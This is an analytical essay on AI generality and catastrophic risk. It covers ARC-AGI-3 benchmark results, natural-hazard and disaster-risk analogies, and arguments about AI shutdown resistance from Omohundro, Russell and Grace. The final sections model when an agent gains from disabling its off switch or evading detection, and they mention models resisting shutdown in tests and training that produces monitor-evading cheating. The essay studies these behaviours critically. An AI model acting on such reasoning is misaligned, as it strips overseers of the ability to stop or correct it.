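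Researchers already disagreed about this when these models appeared. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), most of those who had long worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI) thought it differed in kind from narrow AI. Many newcomers, impressed by recent neural networks, expected step-by-step improvement to lead to AGI.

Mitchell also wrote in 2021 that machines often couldn't transfer what they had learned to new situations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a November 2026 result for Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic. The model scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Its skill reportedly extended to tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained for, and it beat most systems built specially to control robots. A simulation is much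 more orderly than a real kitchen, but this is the kind of transfer Mitchell said machines often lacked, in an area where Moravec's observation would lead us to expect difficulty.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning

A test of generality should use tasks that the system hasn't practised. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, tries to do this with small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of allowed actions, and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than a typical person needs on a first attempt.

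The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 per cent at its launch in March 2026, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. By early July it had reached 7.78 per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

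The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information it can retain. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for the purpose. The score to use when comparing models from different companies is 62.7 per cent.

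Other work confirms how much the harness matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with its reasoning retained and its history compressed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. Zeng and colleagues had their models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. They report scoring about 99 per cent on the public games without changing the underlying models, though ARC Prize hasn't verified this.

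So the very low score in March was probably due in part to the test conditions. A score from a good harness is the better estimate of capability, since anyone who wants to use a model for harm will choose the best harness available.

Astra did more than finish the games. With the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency of this kind to go on separating people from machines. By November the foundation listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. (These are probably not comparable with the 62.7, because the same list puts GPT-6 at 99.95, which is close to its Provider Adapter score.)

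This makes it hard to maintain that AI systems can't learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. Still, ARC Prize states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they always respond to the same action in the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

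Mitchell's most durable point is that a test can fail to measure the ability it is named after. By 2021 machines had beaten people on benchmarks for "reading comprehension" and "language understanding", partly by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. Unfamiliar games leave much less room for shortcuts, but learning a puzzle game still takes only a small part of the ability needed to learn to run a business, where people may disagree about the goal.

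### Do the scores share a common factor?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He explained this by a general factor, usually called *g*. The same idea can be applied to AI models by treating each model as a pupil and each benchmark as a subject:

score = (loading × general factor) + remainder

The general factor has one value for each model. The loading measures how strongly a particular benchmark depends on that factor, and the remainder is whatever the factor doesn't explain.

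A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the single weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. With two benchmarks, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 2. If their correlation *r* is positive, the best weighted sum is (first score + second score) / √2, which has a variance of 1 + *r*. Its share of the total is therefore (1 + *r*) / 2, which is half if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and all of it if they are perfectly correlated.

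ARC Prize lists 19 models from July to November 2026 with scores on all three generations of its benchmark. The first two generations consist of static puzzles rather than games. The correlations are as follows.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | 0.97 |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 | 0.73 |
| ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | 0.77 |

For the two sets of still puzzles, one component explains (1 + 0.97) / 2, or about 98 per cent, of the variance. For all three benchmarks it explains about 88 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the benchmarks were unrelated. Models that are good at one of these tests tend to be good at the others.

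This result is weaker than it sounds. One organisation designed all three benchmarks to measure related things, and 19 models is a small sample. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also mixes results from the two harnesses. More importantly, a common factor may not be a single ability inside the models. A company that spends more on training will usually raise many scores at once, even if they depend on separate skills, much as a rich school may have both a better orchestra and a better football team. The factor also describes how models differ from one another, so we can't use it to infer how any of them compares with people on untested tasks.

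The remaining 12 per cent can also include large differences between models. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and were close on ARC-AGI-2, with 81.7 and 83.9 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55 per cent and Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44 per cent. Some of that gap may come from the harness, but a prediction of the third score from the first two would have been badly wrong for at least one of the models.

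The unevenness is just as clear across unrelated tests. In the figures reported by Hindustan Times, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 4.4 points on a coding benchmark but by 35.1 points on the simulated robot test. Gemini 4 Carbon trails both at coding but leads at automating business tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon topped a well-known index of nine evaluations while coming first on only four of them.

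### Skill on average and skill every time

A benchmark score is usually an average, so different systems can have the same one. Suppose two systems each score 90 per cent. The first always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the other, while the second has a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any task. If we give both systems a task that the first can do and ask for ten correct results in a row, the first will always succeed, but the second will succeed only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

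Small error rates matter more in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 100-step job only about 37 per cent of the time. Real agents can often notice and repair their errors, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but it explains why a system can do very well in a demonstration and still be too unreliable to do an employee's work.

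Leading models also remain unreliable about facts. Tom's Hardware describes a test of knowledge and hallucination (models' tendency to make up answers) scored from −100 to +100. The best score at the time was 54, by Gemini 4 Carbon.

How much this unreliability should reassure us depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose an attacker's system has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into any one company's network, and the attacker tries 100 companies. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The attacker loses little from the 95 or so attempts that fail. But an AI system secretly trying to escape its developers' control might be caught after a single mistake, in which case its unreliability would protect us a good deal.

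### Generality and danger

Generality is evidence about capability, because a system that can learn new tasks can do more things, including harmful ones, and is more likely to get around obstacles its designers didn't foresee. This matters for any argument that greater intelligence would bring greater power. But we can't infer from Astra's skill at unfamiliar games what it would try to do if nobody gave it a game. The chess-playing robot imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which resists being switched off, is worrying because of how it pursues its goal, regardless of how well it plays.

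A model can be dangerous without being generally capable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing. OpenAI has limited the model to approved security customers. A criminal could use a list of such flaws to break into computers, whether or not the model was good at anything else.

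A superhuman chess program is harmless because nothing we rely on depends on who wins at chess. But hospitals, banks and power stations run on software, so a system skilled at breaking software is dangerous even if it can do little else. This is one reason developers set separate capability thresholds for cyberattack. A person using such a system can do what it can't, such as choosing a target and collecting the ransom. An AI system acting on its own would have to do these things itself, which would require considerably more general capability.

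## Natural hazards: harm without intent

Some people find it reassuring that AI systems bear us no malice and probably aren't conscious. The usual reply is that earthquakes, floods and viruses bear us no malice either, and they have killed many millions of people. In steps, the reply goes like this:

1. Earthquakes, floods and viruses kill people.
2. Earthquakes, floods and viruses don't want anything.
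3. So a thing can kill people without wanting anything.
4. So even if an AI system wants nothing, that doesn't prove it is harmless.

The premises are true and the conclusion follows. Anyone who thinks AI must be harmless because it has no intentions is assuming that nothing without intentions can do harm, and a single counterexample, such as an earthquake, refutes that rule. The argument doesn't require AI to be like an earthquake, so listing the differences between them doesn't rebut it.

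But it shows only what is possible, and gives no probability that AI will hurt anyone. Teaspoons want nothing either.

Learning that a system has no malice should lower our estimate of the danger somewhat, because malice would give it one more way to cause harm. In the power-grid example, ruling out deliberate harm removed about a quarter of the risk. So people overstate the point when they say, as they sometimes do, that a lack of malice is no reassurance at all. A lack of consciousness is less reassuring, because a system can pursue a goal without being conscious, as a satellite-navigation program does.

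### A volcano, a virus, a dam builder and a computer worm

The examples used in this reply cause harm in different ways, and AI systems resemble each of them in different respects. Speakers often switch between them as if they were interchangeable.

A volcano does harm without intending to, and AI could too. For example, an error in a program that sets drug doses could harm a patient. But AI lacks a volcano's heat and force. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, points out that AI has no physical effect of its own and has to work through people, machines or weapons. The study compares AI to fuel poured on an existing fire.

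A virus has no goals, but it adapts. Errors in copying make some viruses slightly different from the rest, and the ones that escape people's immunity spread further. A vaccine can stop working well within a few years, although nothing planned a way around it. Something similar can happen when developers train an AI model, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If they penalise a model each time a monitoring program catches it cheating, they may end up with a model that cheats in ways the program misses. Software is also very cheap to copy. But people usually decide which models to copy and run, whereas a virus spreads without anyone choosing it. (Whether natural selection among AI systems would favour dangerous ones is a separate question.)

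The physicist Max Tegmark's well-known example of an anthill includes an agent with a goal. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (2015), he imagines someone in charge of a hydroelectric plant who is about to turn on the water and finds an anthill in the flood zone. The person doesn't hate ants and wouldn't stamp on one for fun, but the ants are harmed because the person has a goal that conflicts with theirs and has more power than they do.

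The dam builder is much more like an AI agent than a volcano is. He has a project, chooses the steps towards it, and would try another design if one failed. An AI agent may likewise choose a step because it is useful, even if it hurts a bystander. The anthill analogy therefore supports a more alarming conclusion than the volcano analogy, but it needs more premises. An AI system would have to pursue some large project, and people would have to be in its way and unable to stop it. The story illustrates these premises but gives no evidence that they are true.

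Tegmark also changed his explanation of why the ants lose. He had earlier said that the builder was more powerful, but in a later video for Big Think he says that his goals prevail over theirs "because I'm smarter". A brilliant engineer without money, concrete or permission to build wouldn't flood anything, so the claim that intelligence leads to power needs its own argument. In the same video he says that, by contrast, babies usually do well living with people far more intelligent than they are, because their parents want what is good for them.

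Ants also had no part in deciding what the dam builder wants, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and can test them before use. Real dam builders are not always free to ignore wildlife, either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter. Congress then exempted the dam from the law, and its owners began filling the reservoir in 1979. Rules can restrain an indifferent builder, but they may not last if the builder has powerful political supporters.

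A tool can do harm because its user supplies the intent. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. People had chosen the target, studied the plant's control equipment and written the worm to make the centrifuges fail. The worm did the damage with no understanding of its purpose. A language model that writes malicious software for a criminal is a similar kind of tool. The main difference is that Stuxnet was useful for one job, while a general-purpose model is useful to people with many different aims, some of them harmful.

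A single AI model could cause harm in more than one of these ways. It might give a wrong dose in one hospital and help a criminal break into another. Whether AI is more like a volcano or a dam builder therefore depends on the kind of harm, and a speaker who uses either comparison should say which kind they mean.

### Volcanoes have a record and AI doesn't

We can estimate how often many natural disasters will happen because they have happened before. Willis and colleagues wrote their study after Congress passed a law in 2022 calling for an assessment of six sources of global catastrophe, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, they give the average time between events. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one in a century is

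1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

The table gives their intervals and the chances that follow from this formula.

| Event | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres across, able to devastate a city | 100 years | 63% |
| Asteroid about 300 metres across, able to devastate a country | 100,000 years | 0.1% |
| Asteroid about 3,000 metres across, causing global devastation | 10 million years | 0.001% |
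| Supervolcanic eruption of the largest class | 15,000 years | 0.7% |

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because cities cover little of the Earth's surface. The intervals are rough, and the geological record of eruptions is incomplete, but they are based on past events that left traces in the ground.

Willis and colleagues give no such figure for AI. They describe the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, which model of the future to use or what probabilities to put into it. They do report a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The median was also 5 per cent in the same survey in 2016, but 2 per cent in a similar one in 2019.

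The 5 per cent figure for AI is a typical opinion about something that has never happened, and it covers a different outcome and period from the 0.7 per cent figure for supervolcanoes, so the two do not show that AI is seven times as dangerous. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* ranks these dangers and finds that AI most likely poses a greater risk to humanity than solar flares, supervolcanoes or pandemics, though it also describes research on such catastrophes as rather speculative. The ranking may be right, but nobody can check AI's place in it by counting past cases.

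Our survival so far is another reason not to worry too much about natural hazards. Human beings have existed for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out in each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. With a 0.1 per cent chance per century, it would have been about 14 per cent. The natural risk of extinction is therefore probably well below 1 per cent a century. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because we could only ever observe a history in which our ancestors survived. We can't reason this way about AI, because general-purpose systems have existed for only a few years and keep changing.

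Willis and colleagues expect the risk from supervolcanoes to stay constant over the next decade, and the risk from asteroids to stay constant or fall as governments get better at spotting and deflecting them. They list the risk from AI as increasing, but can't say by how much, partly because it depends on what people decide to do. In this respect AI is more like nuclear war than supervolcanoes or asteroids. The estimates they found for the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent.

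Natural hazards also differ in how they respond to defences. A river doesn't adapt to a levee, so a levee that held in the last ten storms will probably hold in the next one of the same size. A virus, however, may evolve to evade a vaccine in a few years. A criminal with a capable AI model may learn from a failed attempt and try a different method the same day, and an AI agent working towards its own goal might do so within seconds. The volcano comparison therefore makes AI look too easy to defend against.

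On the other hand, the comparison makes harm from AI look harder to prevent than it is. Nobody can redesign a volcano or decide how large its next eruption will be, and Willis and colleagues found no credible way to stop a supereruption. For AI, they list several options, such as pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and being able to roll back a system that does harm. Companies also decide how capable a model to train and whether to release it.

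That control is incomplete. A company that has published a model's files can't recall the copies. A company that pauses on its own may lose customers to a competitor that carries on. AI also brings benefits, which asteroids and volcanoes don't, so people have good reasons to accept some risk from it. These are difficulties in getting people to act in time, and we learn very little about them from an analogy with earthquakes.

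### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The formula that multiplies capability by intent doesn't help when there is no attacker. Disaster researchers divide risk differently. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* from UNISDR, the United Nations office for disaster risk, treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard means much the same as before, and PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines the other two terms roughly as follows.

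- **Exposure** is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard could reach them.
- **Vulnerability** is the set of physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more likely to suffer harm.

Vulnerability in this sense includes conditions such as poverty and bad housing, which matter even when nobody is attacking, so it is broader than the chance that an attack succeeds.

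*Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* defines a disaster as a serious disruption that results from a hazardous event interacting with exposure, vulnerability and capacity, meaning people's ability to cope. A strong earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard but not a disaster, because almost nothing is exposed to it. Under a city, the same earthquake would expose many people, and the number of deaths would depend on how well the houses were built.

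This division is useful because people can often reduce exposure or vulnerability even when they can't do anything about the hazard. Willis and colleagues give the example of a solar storm that could knock out electricity grids. We can't prevent the storm, but we can bury or shield equipment, keep spare transformers and store enough food to last until the power comes back.

The same approach works for AI. Suppose that 200 hospitals use one AI system to set drug doses. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a serious fault appears, and one hospital in twenty has nobody checking the doses. (All these figures are invented.) The expected number of hospitals where patients come to harm is

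0.1 × 200 × 0.05 = 1 per year

The developer then improves the system and halves the chance of a fault. Because it is now so reliable, 2,000 hospitals adopt it. The expected number becomes

0.05 × 2,000 × 0.05 = 5 per year

The system is twice as safe as before, but the risk is five times as high because exposure has grown tenfold. Anyone who looked only at the system would conclude that the risk had fallen.

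The average also doesn't show whether the harm is spread out or concentrated. If each of the 2,000 hospitals had a separate system with the same chance of a fault, about five would have trouble in a typical year, and nearby hospitals could take some of their patients. With one shared system, nothing goes wrong in most years, but when a fault does appear, it harms patients in 100 hospitals at once.

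Willis and colleagues reason similarly about AI's effects on society. They think that whether a disruption becomes a global catastrophe will depend more on weaknesses in economic and political systems, and on the connections between those systems, than on any revolutionary new ability of AI. They treat planning for recovery from an AI catastrophe as inapplicable because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. That seems too pessimistic. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better prepared for a software fault, a cyberattack or a solar storm, even if it doesn't know which is coming.

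Disaster research is less help with a hazard that adapts, since an attacker would look for the hospitals that don't check their doses.

### Catastrophe without a hostile system

In several accounts, AI could cause a catastrophe without turning against anyone. At a RAND event in 2024, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher on the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, said he was less concerned about a sudden event than about harms that slowly get worse. He compared these harms to climate change.

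Kasirzadeh develops the same comparison in more detail. No single emission of carbon dioxide does noticeable damage, but together they can push the climate past a point from which it may not return. She contrasts this with the philosopher Toby Ord's view of an existential catastrophe as one decisive event. A decisive AI takeover needs a system that can reach practically all critical infrastructure. In her accumulative account, many different systems each affect part of society, and the effects feed back into one another.

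She illustrates it with an imagined world in 2035. Faked video has become so good that people can't tell what is real. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who stop saying what they think and lose trust in institutions. Automated trading makes markets more volatile, and household devices give criminals new ways into networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but this one has lost much of its ability to organise a response.

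Each part of the accumulative account is fairly believable, but it is hard to say how likely the parts are to add up to a collapse. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide and test climate models against past temperatures, but nobody has a comparable way to measure lost trust, or knows how much trust a society can lose. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for others to work out, and says that researchers still need to find the warning signs. Societies also correct themselves. A banking crisis may lead to stricter rules, and a wave of fraud may teach people to be careful. For the accumulative account to be right, damage has to build up faster than societies repair it, and for a long time.

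Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts by assuming away the most familiar dangers. He supposes that no person or machine comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to keep up, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. He then asks whether AI could still lead to an existential catastrophe, and breaks the answer into three claims:

- AI will cause several different kinds of harm.
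- The harms will interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of each on its own.
- The total will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe.

The first claim is the easiest to support. He lists misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, as well as accidents and systemic harms such as falling wages, which result from many people's actions and needn't involve malice. To show how much damage one ordinary cyberattack can do, he cites WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. He also notes that an AI system that makes fewer errors than people could still cause bigger accidents if many other systems depend on it, as in the hospital example.

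The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Suppose a blackout alone would kill 10 people and a wave of false messages alone would kill 1 (these figures are also invented). If both happen together, and people ignore genuine instructions about where to find emergency care, 50 might die instead of 11. Interactions can also reduce harm. AI that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them before anyone attacks, which would lessen several of the harms at once.

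Bales leaves such benefits aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. He compares this to NASA studying possible failures before a space mission without claiming that any of them will happen. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it doesn't establish how likely they are.

In Bostrom's paper-clip example, the machine works out for itself that it should get rid of people. A machine that can't form a long-term plan could also be dangerous if it were superb at running factories, breaking into networks and persuading people. A person who wants power could supply the plan, keep the operation hidden and decide when to act. Everyone else could end up just as powerless as in Bostrom's example. Because the machine wouldn't need to plan, this might also happen sooner.

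It demands more of the person, though. He would have to direct many systems at once without anyone catching or betraying him, and his rivals might have systems just as good. The period in which machines have the skill but lack the ability to plan may also be short, since AI agents already choose many of their own intermediate steps.

### Is this a threat from AI or from people?

A critic may object that people are at fault in most of these stories. Criminals attack power grids, governments spy on their citizens, and hospitals buy systems without checking the results. On this view, calling AI a threat is like blaming a pen for a forged cheque, and it draws attention away from the people responsible.

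In the strict sense of "threat", the critic is right about misuse, because the intent is the criminal's. But AI can still increase the risk. Suppose a thousand people would carry out a certain attack if they could, but only one has the skill. If an AI model gives the skill to nineteen more, there are twenty possible attackers, even though nobody's intentions have changed. We can blame the attackers and still want the developer to restrict access to the model.

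When a river floods a town that should never have been built on low ground, disaster researchers count both the flood and the planners' mistake as causes of the damage. If a faulty AI system harmed patients because a hospital failed to check it, researchers would likewise count both the system's fault and the hospital's failure as causes.

What we should do depends on whether the danger comes from a user or from the system itself. People who organise an attack leave messages and payments that police can look for, and courts can punish them. They are also limited by how many systems each of them can direct. An AI system acting by itself might leave fewer traces and wouldn't need anyone to direct it, so preventing harm from it would depend more on how developers train and monitor it.

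For the same reason, the objection succeeds against anyone who uses these accounts to argue that AI systems will turn on their operators. The harms Bales describes could come from systems that do exactly what someone tells them. Obedient software can be extremely dangerous when a criminal uses it, but it stops when he tells it to. A system that tried to keep going after its operators decided to stop it would be dangerous for a different reason, and the analogies with volcanoes and computer worms give us no grounds to expect such a system.

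## From having a goal to resisting interference

People who expect AI systems to resist their operators usually argue that a system pursuing any goal has a reason to stop anyone who would interrupt it. Popular writing makes the case with examples of a missile, a robot that fetches coffee and a robot that plays chess.

### The missile, the coffee robot and the chess robot

Tegmark uses the example of a heat-seeking missile to answer people who think machines can't have goals. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the simplest explanation of the missile's behavior is that it has the goal of hitting its target. If such a missile were chasing you, you wouldn't be comforted to hear that machines have no goals. Like the satellite-navigation program, the missile keeps adjusting its course towards a result, whether or not it is conscious.

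But the missile doesn't protect itself. It blows itself up when it reaches its goal, and it would do nothing to avoid a signal from its operators to destroy it early. So a machine can pursue a goal persistently, and kill people, without resisting interference.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that having a goal can give a machine a reason to preserve itself. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Nobody gave the robot an instinct to survive, but survival is an instrumental goal because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. It would therefore have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. In slides for a later talk, Russell gives the robot's reasoning in three lines: it must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable the switch.

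The last line doesn't quite follow from the other two. The robot gains by disabling the switch only if somebody might press it, and it will see the gain only if it understands what the switch does. Alignment Forum's *You can't get the coffee if you're dead* limits the claim to agents that understand how being shut down would affect whether they get the coffee, and to cases where nobody has taken measures to prevent the behaviour.

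An earlier example is the chess-playing robot in Omohundro (2008), who wrote that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about the paper, he compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The example is meant to show that even a narrow goal can make a system dangerous in general. Electricity, computers and freedom from interruption are useful for winning at chess, as they are for most other goals.

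Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies drives, and says that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. Ordinary chess programs don't resist shutdown, even though nothing has been added to counteract such a drive. His claim therefore depends on the words "sufficiently advanced", and we need to know what a system must have to qualify.

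Unlike the missile, the coffee robot and the chess robot are imaginary, so they explain the argument without adding evidence for it. Omohundro later argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, you should try to stay on. He adds that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily. But "should" here means only that staying on would serve the goal. Whether a particular machine will do what serves its goal is a separate and harder question.

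### Four premises

With the missing steps filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. The system selects its actions by their expected effect on a goal.
2. It represents interference, such as someone switching it off, as an obstacle to the goal.
3. It has actions available that would prevent the interference.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs preventing it.

If all four are true, the system will try to prevent the interference. The premises are true of some machines and not of others.

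| | Thermostat | Chess engine | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects actions by expected effect on a goal | No | Yes, within the game | To some extent |
| Represents interference as an obstacle | No | No | It can |
| Has actions that would prevent it | No | No | Depends on its access |
| Values nothing that outweighs preventing it | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise | Depends on its training |

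A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold. It doesn't predict what the heating will do, and it can't register being unplugged as a setback.

A chess engine looks ahead. It will give up a rook to save its king, and if you block one defence it finds another. But it represents only pieces and squares and can only choose moves, so it can neither represent its power supply nor act to protect it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes this point against Omohundro, arguing that programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space and that the goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would let the program search more chess positions, but it would never lead to a plan to protect the power supply.

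This is right about chess engines, including superhuman ones, but Omohundro was describing a different machine. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal, so by definition his robot's search space includes actions that affect its plug. A mediocre chess program that had information about its power supply and could send emails would be more worrying than a perfect one that had information only about chess.

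A general-purpose agent can be that kind of machine. Suppose a company asks one to finish a long programming job on its servers. The agent's training covered computers, so it can work out that the job will stop if an administrator ends its process. It may have permission to edit the script that would end the process. Some models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests.

The doubtful premises for such an agent are that it chooses actions by their effect on a goal and that nothing matters more to it than preventing interference.

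### How consistently do agents pursue their goals?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of systems, from an ordinary thermostat, to an imagined one that also controls the windows, to one that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A system can tend to bring about a result in many situations without taking every opportunity to do so.

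Her example is a household robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house very reliably, but it doesn't search for new ways to tidy, so we shouldn't expect it to discover that locking the owner out would help. Similarly, an AI system might make forecasts and strategic plans like someone trying to make a supermarket profitable, but never consider manipulating people's brains, because that isn't part of the pattern of behaviour it learned.

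Omohundro answers with an argument from economics. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could drive in circles for ever, wasting petrol and never becoming better off by your own standards. Omohundro argues that a system that can modify itself would detect and remove such waste. In the limit, it would become a rational agent that maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the values it assigns to possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability.

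Grace accepts that there is some pressure in this direction, but doubts that it always leads there. Her example is a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and corrects this by lowering oranges to the value of pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle. She also notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unexpected ways, and buyers of AI may prefer the same.

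Her doubts are a reason to think a given system is less likely to resist interference, but they don't rule it out. An agent that looks for ways around ordinary obstacles has some of the tendency that Omohundro describes, and customers pay for agents partly because they do this. A company may want a program to keep working overnight when a website is down or a password has expired. Such an agent has to treat an administrator's decision to stop it differently from an expired password, and being good at finishing jobs won't by itself make it do so.

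### When disabling the switch pays

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent and not finishing is worth 0. The agent has a 0.90 chance of finishing if it leaves its off switch alone and a 0.98 chance if it disables the switch. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Disabling the switch raises the expected value by 0.08, so an agent that cares only about finishing disables it.

Suppose the agent also assigns a penalty of 0.10 to disabling the switch. Disabling is then worth 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88, and the agent leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.08 reverses the choice. Russell's coffee robot disables its switch because fetching coffee is the only objective he gave it.

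It is harder to choose a penalty that always works. The 0.08 depends on how likely people are to use the switch. If *q* is the chance of finishing when nobody interferes, and *s* is the chance that someone presses the switch, then

chance of finishing if the agent complies = *q*(1 − *s*)

gain from disabling the switch = *q* − *q*(1 − *s*) = *qs*

Here *q* is 0.98 and *s* is about 0.082. If the operators become suspicious and *s* rises to 0.5, the gain is 0.49, and a penalty of 0.10 no longer deters the agent. A penalty that works in normal conditions may therefore fail when the operators most want to use the switch. To work for every value of *s*, the penalty would have to be at least as large as *q*.

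The designers also have to describe what they are penalising. Omohundro considers giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code, and suggests that it might build other agents to do the forbidden work instead. Similarly, an agent penalised for touching its switch might persuade the administrator not to press it.

The risk of being caught can restrain an agent even when there is no penalty. If an attempt to disable the switch has a probability *d* of being caught, and the operators then end the task, the attempt is worth 0.98(1 − *d*). That exceeds the 0.90 the agent expects from leaving the switch alone only if *d* is below about 0.082, which is also the chance that someone would have pressed the switch. Such an agent complies because the attempt is too likely to fail, and it would stop complying if worse monitoring brought *d* below that threshold.

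Russell's remedy is to make the robot unsure of its goal. It should aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* formalizes the problem with a robot that can disable its off switch and a human who can press it. A robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, but uncertainty about its goal can change that incentive.

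Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The robot does better to leave the switch working if the human knows whether the plan is good and stops it only if it is bad, because the expected value is then 0.6.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*, and the robot should still leave it alone if *e* is below 0.4. But a robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing from letting a fallible human stop it. Russell's remedy therefore depends on the robot remaining uncertain in the right way, and on developers being able to give it this aim. It does show that resistance to shutdown follows from having a goal that the system takes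 as fixed and known, not from merely having a goal.

### Turner's theorems

Bostrom generalised Omohundro's argument into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as survival, resources, information and keeping their goals unchanged, because these increase the chance of reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Many writers group these things together as power.

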